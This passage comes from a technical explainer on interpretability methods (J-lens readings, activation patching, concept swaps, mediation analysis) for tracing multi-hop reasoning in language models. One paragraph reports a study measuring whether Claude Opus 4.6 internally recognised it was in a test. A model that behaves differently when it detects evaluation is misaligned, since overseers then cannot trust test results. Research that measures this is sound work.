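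If we read both entities at "is", however, the answer came first on average in three of the six models. The averages for the two entities also cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46–75% of correct cases and the answer at "is" in 71–86%. We cannot tell from the averages how often the order was right for individual questions.

The paper's title refers to the hypothesis mentioned earlier, that models fail when they complete the first hop too late. The timing only partly supports this. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on failed questions and layer 8.9 on correct ones. It also appeared later on failed questions in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

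Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation with back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reran the model from there, so that the layers in between could process the vector again. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

These percentages describe what back-patching could achieve with the best choice of layers, because the researchers picked the pair of layers after seeing the results. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching would be practical only with a way to choose the layers beforehand.

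*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) still attributes two-hop failures to bridge entities that resolve too late. It also finds that the second hop reads the bridge entity over a range of layers, starting at layer 10 in Qwen2.5. When the researchers added facts to the model, aligning the bridge entity's representation at the end of this range gave accuracies of 0.62–0.71, versus 0.57–0.59 at the start. The first layer at which a bridge entity is decodable may therefore matter less than whether it stays usable until the second hop has finished reading it.

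### Layer-order inversion

The expected order fails in longer questions. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J 6B (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024) on two- to four-hop questions from a dataset called MQuAKE. For each model, they kept only the questions where it answered both the whole question and every separate hop correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3. They then used Patchscopes to compare the layers at which bridge entities became decodable at the question's subject with the layer at which the answer became decodable at the question's last token. They used the term layer-order inversion for cases where the answer became decodable at the earlier layer.

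They report how often it happened for the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B. The last column converts their figures into an average order score, with half a point for ties:

| Hops | Questions with both entities decodable | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge entity first | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 0.25 |

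With two hops, the score is only a little above the 0.5 expected by chance. With four hops, it is far below 0.5, which random errors in the layers could not explain. But Patchscopes found both entities in only about 42–56% of the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, and the other questions may differ.

The inversion is much less clear in the averages. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6 and the answer at layer 4.2. After the filtering described earlier, the figures were 5.9 and 5.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4, well before the answer at layer 9.5.

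We can also score the order of all four entities in Llama 3's four-hop questions, using the average layer at which each first appears. Over the subject, only one of the six pairs is in the right order, but filtering the outputs raises this to five. Over the last token, the order is completely reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2, the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. Filtering does not change that order, so the reversal at the last token is the more reliable finding.

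Liu and colleagues explain the inversion as broad recall followed by extraction. In the lower layers, the MLPs recall many facts related to the words so far, which may include the answer before the model has found every bridge entity. Attention in the upper layers then selects the facts that matter for the answer. An early "Austin" would make the answer more likely without the model having derived it. On this account, back-patching works by strengthening early recall at the lower layer. Biran and colleagues' explanation also predicts that back-patching will help, so its success does not favour either explanation.

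To test whether the early recall matters, Liu and colleagues ran the model with noise added to the subject, copied one activation at a time from that run into a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing activations in the lower layers at the last few tokens had more effect than replacing those at the subject, especially in questions with more hops. In Llama 3, it had much less effect than replacing those at the subject.

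This is some evidence against the idea that early recall explains both results. In Llama 3, the answer came before the first bridge entity on average, but early activations at the last tokens had little effect. GPT-J relied more on those activations, but its answer did not come before the first bridge entity on average. Llama 3, at least, may make little use of the early answer even though it can be decoded.

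### Late readings and early answers

The inversion shows that a bridge entity does not always become decodable at a lower layer than the concepts that depend on it. The model could still derive the concepts in the expected order, because a concept can first become decodable at a different layer from the one where the model computes it.

The model may represent a concept before a lens can decode it. The R-lens decoded "Japan" twelve layers before the J-lens did on the same prompt. If only the bridge entity were delayed that much, most of the orders discussed here would reverse. The arithmetic example has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues also traced it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 21 appeared in the J-space already computed. Swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 hardly changed the answer, which suggests that the model did the first addition in a form the lens does not show.

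A bridge entity may also form at a position that nobody checked. Liu and colleagues compared the subject with the last token, but a four-hop question has several relation words, and the model may compute some of the hops at those words.

A model can also recall an answer before deriving it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides evidence of this in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, probes identified the model's final answer well above chance (28%) while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the final answer became decodable much more gradually. The model may start with a good guess on familiar questions and need its written reasoning for harder ones.

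Early answer readings need a further check, because they may not represent a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B partway through its written reasoning, where the next answer the model mentions may not be its final one. From layer 20 upwards, trained classifiers identified the next answer with 91–97% accuracy, but the final answer with only about 20%. A weak signal for the final answer could still have been present, but a researcher who tested only cases where the two answers matched could easily have mistaken a signal for the next answer for an early decision.

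Patching layer by layer, as in the arithmetic experiment, helps resolve these doubts. If changing the bridge entity affects the answer only in layers below those where changing the answer itself works, the model used the two in the expected order, regardless of the layer where each first becomes decodable. Liu and colleagues' interventions disturbed everything at a cell at once, so they cannot separate the bridge entity's effect from the answer's.

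### Order across positions

When concepts appear at different positions, comparing their layers doesn't show whether the first could have influenced the second. If "Texas" appears at layer 10 over "is" and "Austin" at layer 20 over "Dallas", they are in the right order by layer, but information cannot flow back from "is" to "Dallas". A stricter score counts a pair only if the first concept's cell can influence the second's under the reachability rule.

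The chance levels are then lower. If we place two concepts at random in different cells of the earlier grid of 30 layers and ten positions, the first can influence the second about 27% of the time. With three concepts, the first can influence the second and the second can influence the third about 3% of the time, compared with 17% if we consider only the order of layers.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied computation spread over many positions. They put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and the model's answer. These tokens carry no information, but they give the model more positions to compute in. With them, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, rose from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers. Kimi K2, with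 a trillion parameters, improved from 18% to 36% on the equations and from 27% to 36% on the sums.

The researchers read the filler positions with the logit lens, considering only number tokens. For sums of two facts, the first number was clearest over the first few dots and the second over later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. Since either number could come first, the order score depends only on whether the sum came after both, which it did. In wrong answers, both numbers appeared but the sum didn't, so the models had recalled the facts but failed to add the numbers. A J-lens gave its strongest readings at the same layers and positions.

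When solving the equations without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the chain at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the steps kept this order by depth but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler computation therefore looks more like a single pass through the layers with extra positions than like a hidden chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues caution, however, that this comparison is visual and covers one task.

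The researchers also tested whether the models use the contents of particular filler positions. Attention reads each earlier position through stored vectors called keys and values. The researchers copied these vectors from the filler positions of one sum into those of another that shared one of its two numbers. With 50 dots, transplanting all the filler positions moved the source sum's answer from rank 88 to rank 18 on average. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most often decodable produced 93% of this shift, while the other 41 positions had little effect. The result for the second number was similar. The numbers' positions are therefore not just an artefact of the lens, but a better rank is a weaker result than a changed answer. In a simpler task with 100 dots, the model gave the source prompt's answer in 13% of cases.

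Brauer and colleagues also built an automatic method for finding intermediate values that aren't known in advance. For each cell, it subtracts the average lens reading over many examples, which removes tokens that always rank highly. It then adds up the scores over all cells and gives the top 50 tokens to another language model, which guesses the intermediate values. On the four kinds of task they tried, the right values were among its top two guesses 82–94% of the time. Because this sum discards the layers and positions, the method finds the concepts in a chain but not their order.

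### Order in latent tokens

Position is a better guide to order in models that feed their hidden states back in as input. A CODI model produces its latent tokens one at a time, and each can use the finished results of the earlier ones. A value that appears at the third latent token can therefore contribute to a value at the fifth, whichever layers the two values appear in.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe earlier work, from 2025, on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. On three-step word problems, the model stored the first two results in its third and fifth latent tokens. If the steps were 6 + 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19, we would expect 8 at the third token and 24 at the fifth. The researchers confirmed with activation patching that the model's answers depended on these values. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced one of the two vectors with an average from problems that had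 the same intermediate value, but fell when the average came from problems with a different value.

The problems came from templates that always required two intermediate values, so the pattern may be specific to those templates. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their CODI model also seemed to calculate at some latent tokens and not at others, but the two kinds did not clearly alternate. A procedure limited to the third and fifth tokens could miss values in other models or problems.

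Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate value is known. They trained a small CODI model with three layers to apply the rule

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

starting from s(1) = x(1), where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With inputs of 7, 3 and 4, the bridge value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 and the answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39.

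For two hops, the bridge value was readable at all six latent tokens. The researchers then gave the model a wrong second input and patched in activations from a correct run. Patching the first latent token restored about 80% of the lost accuracy and patching the second restored about 70%, but patching the later ones restored none. The bridge value was therefore still readable at tokens where changing it no longer affected the answer. A procedure that places the value where its reading is strongest might choose one of these later tokens.

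For three hops, the model formed both bridge values. From four hops onwards, only the last one or two were reliably decodable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the task's arithmetic, which can make earlier values partly irrelevant. For example, if the next input is 10, both 7 and 12 lead to 21, so the model does not need to distinguish between them. When they used a prime number in place of 50, this merging largely disappeared. The intermediate values then became harder to decode or vanished, and accuracy fell.

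If a chain has four intermediate values and only the last two are readable, those two may still appear in the right order and score 1. The score should therefore be reported with the share of expected concepts it covers, which is 50% here.

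## Scoring activation strength

An order score counts a concept that barely passes the threshold the same as one at the top of the list. A strength score distinguishes them by measuring how high each concept's reading is. Neither score requires an intervention.

### Measures of strength

There are several ways to measure strength, and each depends on something besides the concept itself:

| Measure | What it measures | What else affects it |
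|---|---|---|
| Inner product with a J-lens vector | How strongly the activation promotes a token | The lengths of both vectors |
| Lens probability | The token's share after softmax | The scores of all the other tokens |
| Rank | How many tokens score higher | How closely the scores are bunched |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the activation and the concept's direction | How similar activations usually are to that direction |
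| Feature activation | How active a trained feature is | The scale of the feature's weights |

Barez and colleagues describe the inner product as showing how strongly the current activation will promote the token in the model's outputs. Dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose an activation makes the same angle with the J-lens vectors for "Texas" and "Ohio", but the "Texas" vector is twice as long. The inner product is then twice as large for Texas, while the cosine similarities are equal.

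Probabilities have a different problem because they must sum to 1 across all tokens. If "Texas", "texas" and "Texan" have equal scores, none of them can have a probability above 1/3, however clearly the activation encodes the state.

Measured strength also depends on the lens. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model had to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. For the same activation, the logit lens showed only punctuation fragments, with probabilities around 0.001.

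### Comparing layers and concepts

The same J-lens score can be unusual at one layer and ordinary at another. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few tokens' scores stood out from the rest much more in the middle layers than in the last few, and hardly at all in the first third. The J-lens vectors in the early layers also occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, so an activation close to one of them will often be close to many others.

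Some tokens are also more likely than others to get high scores. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, discusses this using the example of a Chinese prompt for which the J-lens showed the English word "big". If English tokens tend to have longer vectors, their scores will vary more, so they will appear more often in a list of the highest scores.

*J-Comm* (2026), a method for passing information between AI agents through their activations, scales every J-lens direction to a length of 1. This removes the advantage of longer vectors, but a direction can still have a high average score across all kinds of text. To correct for this, we can use a standard score:

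z = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the concept's score in a cell, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that concept's scores at the same layer over unrelated prompts. Suppose "Texas" scores 12 at layer 15, where its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, and "Austin" scores 9 at layer 24, where its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. "Texas" has the higher raw score, but "Austin" has the higher z, at 3 compared with 2.

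Taking the peak over many cells inflates the score. If z followed a normal distribution and 300 cells were independent, the highest z would average about 2.9 by chance. Real cells are not independent, so it is safer to compare the peak with a control concept's peak over the same cells.

Gurnee and colleagues measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test. They took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens, subtracted the average for 100 unrelated control words, and averaged the result over the middle layers. They compared this score with a separate method, in which a trained model describes activations in ordinary text. A position that the other method flagged as showing awareness of a test had a higher score than an unflagged position about 85% of the time. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average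 score fell in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

### From concepts to a chain

A chain has several readings, and we may want to combine them into one number. The example below uses invented readings on a scale from 0 to 1 to compare three simple ways of doing this:

| Readings in the chain | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
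| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The first chain has the higher mean even though one of its concepts is almost unreadable, while the second has the higher minimum and product. A chain is supposed to pass through all of its concepts, so a summary that lets two strong readings make up for a missing one seems wrong.

However, the product penalises long chains. Five concepts with readings of 0.8 have a product of 0.33, which is less than the 0.36 for two concepts with readings of 0.6. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n readings, corrects for this and gives these chains scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Products are also unsuitable for standard scores, because two concepts with a z of −2 would have a positive product of 4.

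The minimum doesn't have these problems, but it can depend entirely on one concept that the lens reads badly, such as a person's name with several tokens, so it is best reported with the individual readings. All these summaries should exclude the final answer, because its reading will be high in the last layers whichever chain we propose.

### Recall and consistency in Llama 2

In a 2024 study of two-hop questions, Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether the strength of a bridge entity matters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types and three sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

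Their internal entity recall score is the log probability that the logit lens assigns to the first token of the bridge entity's name at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed the description to "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" and scored the same name again. If the model works out who the singer is, the name should score higher with the original description. Because each comparison uses the same name and layer, it needs no further normalisation.

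The second score measures whether the model uses what it knows about the bridge entity. It compares the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H(q, p) = −Σ p log q is the cross-entropy, summed over the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues preferred this to checking the answer because a model may be wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is and still use its mistaken belief in both prompts.

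The consistency score rises with confidence as well as agreement. Suppose the one-hop prompt gives two names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the two-hop prompt gives them the same probabilities, the score is −0.673. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the score rises to −0.664, even though the two outputs now differ.

To link the two scores, the researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise recall fastest. They then checked whether moving in that direction would raise consistency. By chance, this should happen half the time, and a model with random weights confirmed that figure. The results at the best layer for each model were:

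| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with a different song or other named item | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The larger models recalled the bridge entity more often, but raising recall did not raise their consistency more often than it did in smaller models. Results varied widely by type of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the 70B model had higher recall with the right anthem in essentially all 38 prompts, and raising recall raised consistency in 82% of them. But only five of the 52 question types exceeded 80% on the consistency test in the 70B model, compared with ten in the 7B model.

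In the 7B model, a prompt passed both the first and the third test in the table at most 46% of the time. If the two tests were independent, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%. The comparison is rough because the best layers differ between tests, but it suggests that a model with higher recall on a prompt was hardly more likely to benefit from raising that recall further.

The 71% for the 7B model also came from its last layer. Under the reachability rule, a last-layer reading at "Superstition" cannot contribute to the answer. It may instead show that the model is predicting the singer's name as the next words, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". The consistency test counts only the direction of the change, so any increase passes, however small.

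### Workspace loading

Gurnee and colleagues found a closer connection between strength and use in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it prompts such as "the capital of France is" and swapped the J-lens directions for France and another country, such as China. If the model uses these directions to identify the country, it should answer "Beijing".

They tried 192 swaps, covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction in 76 cases, or 40%. At double strength, this rose to 101 cases, or 53%.

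Most of the failures were swaps where the original concept had been weak in the lens. The researchers measured this strength as "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector during a normal run, averaged over the positions of the concept and of the model's answer. Loading predicted well whether a swap would succeed. Countries had the highest loading, and 42 of their 48 swaps worked at normal strength. Number words had the lowest, and none of their 48 swaps worked.

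This connection arises partly because the swap exchanges the amounts of the two directions in the activation. If the activation contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, the swap removes 4 units of France and adds 4 of China. If it contains 1.2 units of France and 1 of China, the swap changes each by only 0.2. The intervention is therefore weaker for a weakly loaded concept and could fail even if the model depends on that concept. The extra successes at double strength suggest that this happened in some cases.

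The number words illustrate the difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may differ from the direction for that number's token. These experiments also used concepts named in the prompt, so they don't show how well loading predicts the outcome for unspoken concepts such as Texas.

### Strong readings with little effect

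A concept can have a strong reading but little effect on the answer. In the Spanish-passage experiment described earlier, the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, but swapping it had a clear effect only in the two that asked about the language, where the answer changed on essentially every trial. For instance, the word for "hello" became "Bonjour" and the pre-euro currency changed from the peseta to the franc.

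Weak loading can't explain these failures, because the other tasks had similar readings and the same kind of swap worked in them. The strength of a reading alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares changes in strength with changes in the answer by replacing three components of a model's computation, one at a time, with those from an input in another language. All three replacements raised the J-lens reading for the other language by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but they raised that language's lead over an unrelated alternative in the model's answer by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. Across individual trials, the correlations between the two effects were only 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that activation size was a poor guide to influence in GPT-2 Medium.

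A strong reading may also come from association. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readings included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 animals, after the model had read only a few words, most of the words in the list had reached the top 25, including many it had not read yet.

Instructions can have a similar effect. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, the reading for "python" rose by several standard deviations. The output of a probe for the actual programming language, with the probe's J-space part removed, hardly changed.

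A model may use a concept to avoid an answer. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for the implied concept from layers 38–54 (numbered on a scale from 0 to 100) barely changed the model's ability to name the concept. But when the task was to avoid the concept, the model failed about five times as often. A strong "France" reading in those layers would therefore not have shown that the concept was pushing the model towards the answer "France".

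A strong reading that exceeds those of suitable controls is good evidence that the concept is decodable in that cell. This makes the concept worth testing with an intervention, but does not show that the model used the concept as a step.

### Weak readings of information the model uses

A model can also use information that doesn't appear among the top J-lens readings. In the line-wrapping experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the line at about the right place, which requires some information about how many characters a line contains. Yet in the example that Gurnee and colleagues describe, no number appeared among the top J-lens readings anywhere in the prompt.

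When researchers asked the model how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The same swap had no effect in the line-wrapping task. The pattern held across 11 passages.

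The two questions show that the J-lens can read line lengths in this model, so a gap in the vocabulary alone doesn't explain why they are absent during line wrapping. The failed swap is weaker evidence, because there is little to exchange when an activation has almost no reading for any number. The model must have had the information in some other form.

Grammatical tense gave a similar result. A sentence in the past tense raised a tense probe's score by about six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens rankings. A concept can also be important when its cosine similarity is small, since the J-space typically holds only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector.

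In other cases, the lens has no suitable word. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template-lens vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of their names did not. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports a larger test of such concept swaps, using directions derived from a J-lens. The new concept's answer gained prominence in 27.6–60.2% of trials, depending on the model.

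A weak reading is therefore better evidence that the model isn't using a concept if the same lens gives a strong reading for that concept in a similar prompt where the model has to report it. Even then, the model could be using the information in a form the lens can't read, as it did when wrapping lines.

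## Scoring the causal links between concepts

To score a causal link, researchers have to change one concept during a run and measure what else changes. They can remove the concept, swap it for another, or copy in an activation from another run.

### Ablation

Ablation removes something from the model's activations. Zero ablation replaces a whole activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the mean, because zero is not a special value for a model's activations.

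Both versions discard everything in the activation. To remove a single concept, we subtract only the part that lies along its direction:

h_new = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the cell's vector and d is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If h · d is 3 for the Texas direction, we subtract 3d from h, which leaves a vector with no component along d. The model then continues its run, and we compare the new answer with the original.

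An intervention might change the answer simply by damaging the activation. To check, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeats each ablation with the direction for an unrelated word. Removing the concept a question was about left 61–72% of correct answers intact, depending on the model, while removing the unrelated direction left all of them intact.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) both ablates and amplifies attention heads that carry the bridge entity in multilingual questions. Mean-ablating the heads specific to one language did more harm than ablating random heads, in both models and every language. When the researchers amplified these heads on questions the models had got wrong, accuracy rose as the amplification increased.

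### Activation patching

Activation patching lets researchers choose which information to change. For the Dallas prompt, the steps are:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, for example by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland". This is the corrupted prompt, and the original is the clean one.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one cell with the vector saved from the same cell.
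4. Measure how far the output moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin".
5. Repeat for the other cells.

The request for a capital has the same wording in both prompts, so this procedure can find cells that carry the city or the state but will miss cells that only cause the model to name a capital.

The normalised patching effect puts the result on a common scale:

E = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

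Here m is usually the logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of the other. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 on the clean prompt and trails by 4 on the corrupted one. If a patch gives "Austin" a lead of 2, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean run, and 0 means it behaves like the corrupted run.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values can fall outside this range. When the model ranks the wrong answer above the right one on the clean prompt, the denominator can be negative, which would make an improvement count as harm. The paper therefore uses the denominator's absolute value.

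Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer, while the procedure above tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the two tests can give different results. If the answer needs two pieces of information and the corrupted prompt lacks both, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one spoils the answer. If the model has two routes that each produce the answer, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss a concept that the model uses.

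Some components also act as backups, taking over when researchers disable another component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. In that case, a component that normally adds 10 to a token's score would appear to add only 3.

The choice of m also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, an early model, the last token of the subject looked more important when m was probability than when it was logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit difference more. The same increase in a token's score can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on its starting probability.

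But a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model's support for the competing answer. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Austin" a score of 2 and "Sacramento" a score of 6. A patch that only lowers "Sacramento" to 2 has a normalised effect of 0.5, although the score for "Austin" is unchanged. The two scores are therefore worth checking separately.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) calculates the normalised effect twice for each model component. One score uses the first-hop question and compares the correct bridge entity with the one that the corrupted prompt implies. The other uses the full question and compares the two final answers. A component with two high scores helps the model find Texas and produce "Austin". Since the scores come from different questions, they do not show that the component affects "Austin" through Texas.

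### Concept swaps

Patching a cell transfers every difference between the two runs. A concept swap exchanges two chosen concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the formula as

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the vector in the cell.
- V is a matrix with two columns, the J-lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement.
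- V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying it by h gives c, the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to reproducing h.
- σ exchanges the two numbers in c.

In an invented example with three coordinates, the Texas direction is (1, 0, 0), the California direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (4.6, 0.8, 7). This vector h contains 4 units of Texas and 1 of California, so c = (4, 1). The inner product of h with the California direction would be 3.4 because the two directions overlap, and the pseudoinverse corrects for that overlap.

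Exchanging the amounts gives σ(c) = (1, 4), so the swap removes 3 units of Texas and adds 3 of California. The patched vector is (3.4, 3.2, 7). The third coordinate, which is unrelated to either state, stays the same.

Researchers usually make the swap at every position over a range of layers, because the model may represent the concept in several of these places. The advantage of a swap is that researchers can predict the specific new answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

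### Three tests of a link

Suppose a candidate chain runs from concept A to concept B and then to the answer. We can test three things:

- A affects the answer. We change A and measure the answer.
- A affects B. We change A and measure the reading for B in a later cell.
- A affects the answer through B. We change A, hold B at the value it had in the normal run, and see how much of the change in the answer disappears.

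Only the last test establishes the link proposed in the chain. A could affect the answer without involving B, or change B without anything later in the model using B.

The table shows four invented models in which A and B have strengths a and b, both normally equal to 1:

| Model | Rule for b | Score of the answer | Normal score | Remove A | Remove A, hold B at 1 | Share through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
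| Separate causes | b = 1 | 3a + 2b | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| By-product | b = a | 5a | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Chain | b = a | 5b | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| Two routes | b = a | 2a + 3b | 5 | 0 | 3 | 60% |

The last column is an illustrative score, the share of the points lost by removing A that return when we hold B fixed. The model with two routes loses 5 points when we remove A and regains 3 of them, or 60%, when we hold B fixed.

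In the model with separate causes, both concepts matter, since removing A lowers the score from 5 to 2 and removing B lowers it to 3. But removing A leaves B unchanged, so there is no link between them. Similarly, in the Dallas graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" both promoted "Austin", but inhibiting "capital" hardly affected "Texas". A chain with "say a capital" as the step before "Texas" would be wrong, even though both are important.

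Showing that A affects B, that B affects the answer, and that A affects the answer does not prove that A affects the answer through B. Suppose the answer depends on A directly and on whether B is above 2, and that removing A lowers B from 5 to 3. Removing B entirely would change the answer, but lowering it to 3 would not.

This kind of test is called mediation analysis. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies it to two-hop problems by dividing the total effect of the input on the answer into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. To measure the indirect effect, we can keep the original input but give the mediator the value it would have had with a different input. Suppose changing Dallas to Oakland lowers the lead of "Austin" by 8, and changing only the model's representation of the state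 lowers it by 6. The indirect effect is then three quarters of the total.

The paper interprets a weak indirect effect as a sign that the mediator plays little part for the inputs tested. This interpretation is justified only if the intervention captures the whole mediator. If the chosen direction contains only half of what the model encodes about Texas, the effect of the other half will look like a direct effect. The same problem arises when B is held fixed.

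Path patching is more precise than ordinary patching because it passes a change in one component to only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish mediation, where A affects the answer only through B, from a case where A affects the answer directly and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens that effect. Ordinary patching of the components cannot tell these cases apart, but path patching can because only the second has a direct connection from A to the answer.

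### Two-hop swaps in Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues tested concept swaps on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

Other swaps changed steps that were not facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the J-lens showed "fight" as its planned rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another prompt, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

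The researchers then ran swaps on 50 two-hop factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. They counted a swap as successful if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

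The "ant" direction might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would also insert part of the answer. As described earlier, though, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth before swapping the answer did, which is evidence against this.

Swaps in the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also suggest that the direction for a number does not simply carry an answer with it. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate result 42 with 63 made 70 the top prediction (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the direction for 63 had simply carried an answer, both swaps should have favoured the same number.

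The J-lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model seems to have combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation, which a chain of numbers alone would omit.

These swaps measure the effect of each concept on the answer. The result of 133 strongly suggests that the model doubled the replacement for 21, but a direct test would swap 21 for 63 while holding 42 fixed. If 21 affects the answer only through 42, the answer should stay at 49.

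Gurnee and colleagues also built an attribution graph for this calculation, using J-lens vectors as the nodes. Both 21 and "doubled" had edges into 42. The edge from "doubled" was fairly weak, even though swapping that concept changed the answer. Most of the influence on the output came from parts of the activations that the J-lens vectors did not cover. Such a graph can suggest links to test, but its edge weights do not reliably measure how much each link matters.

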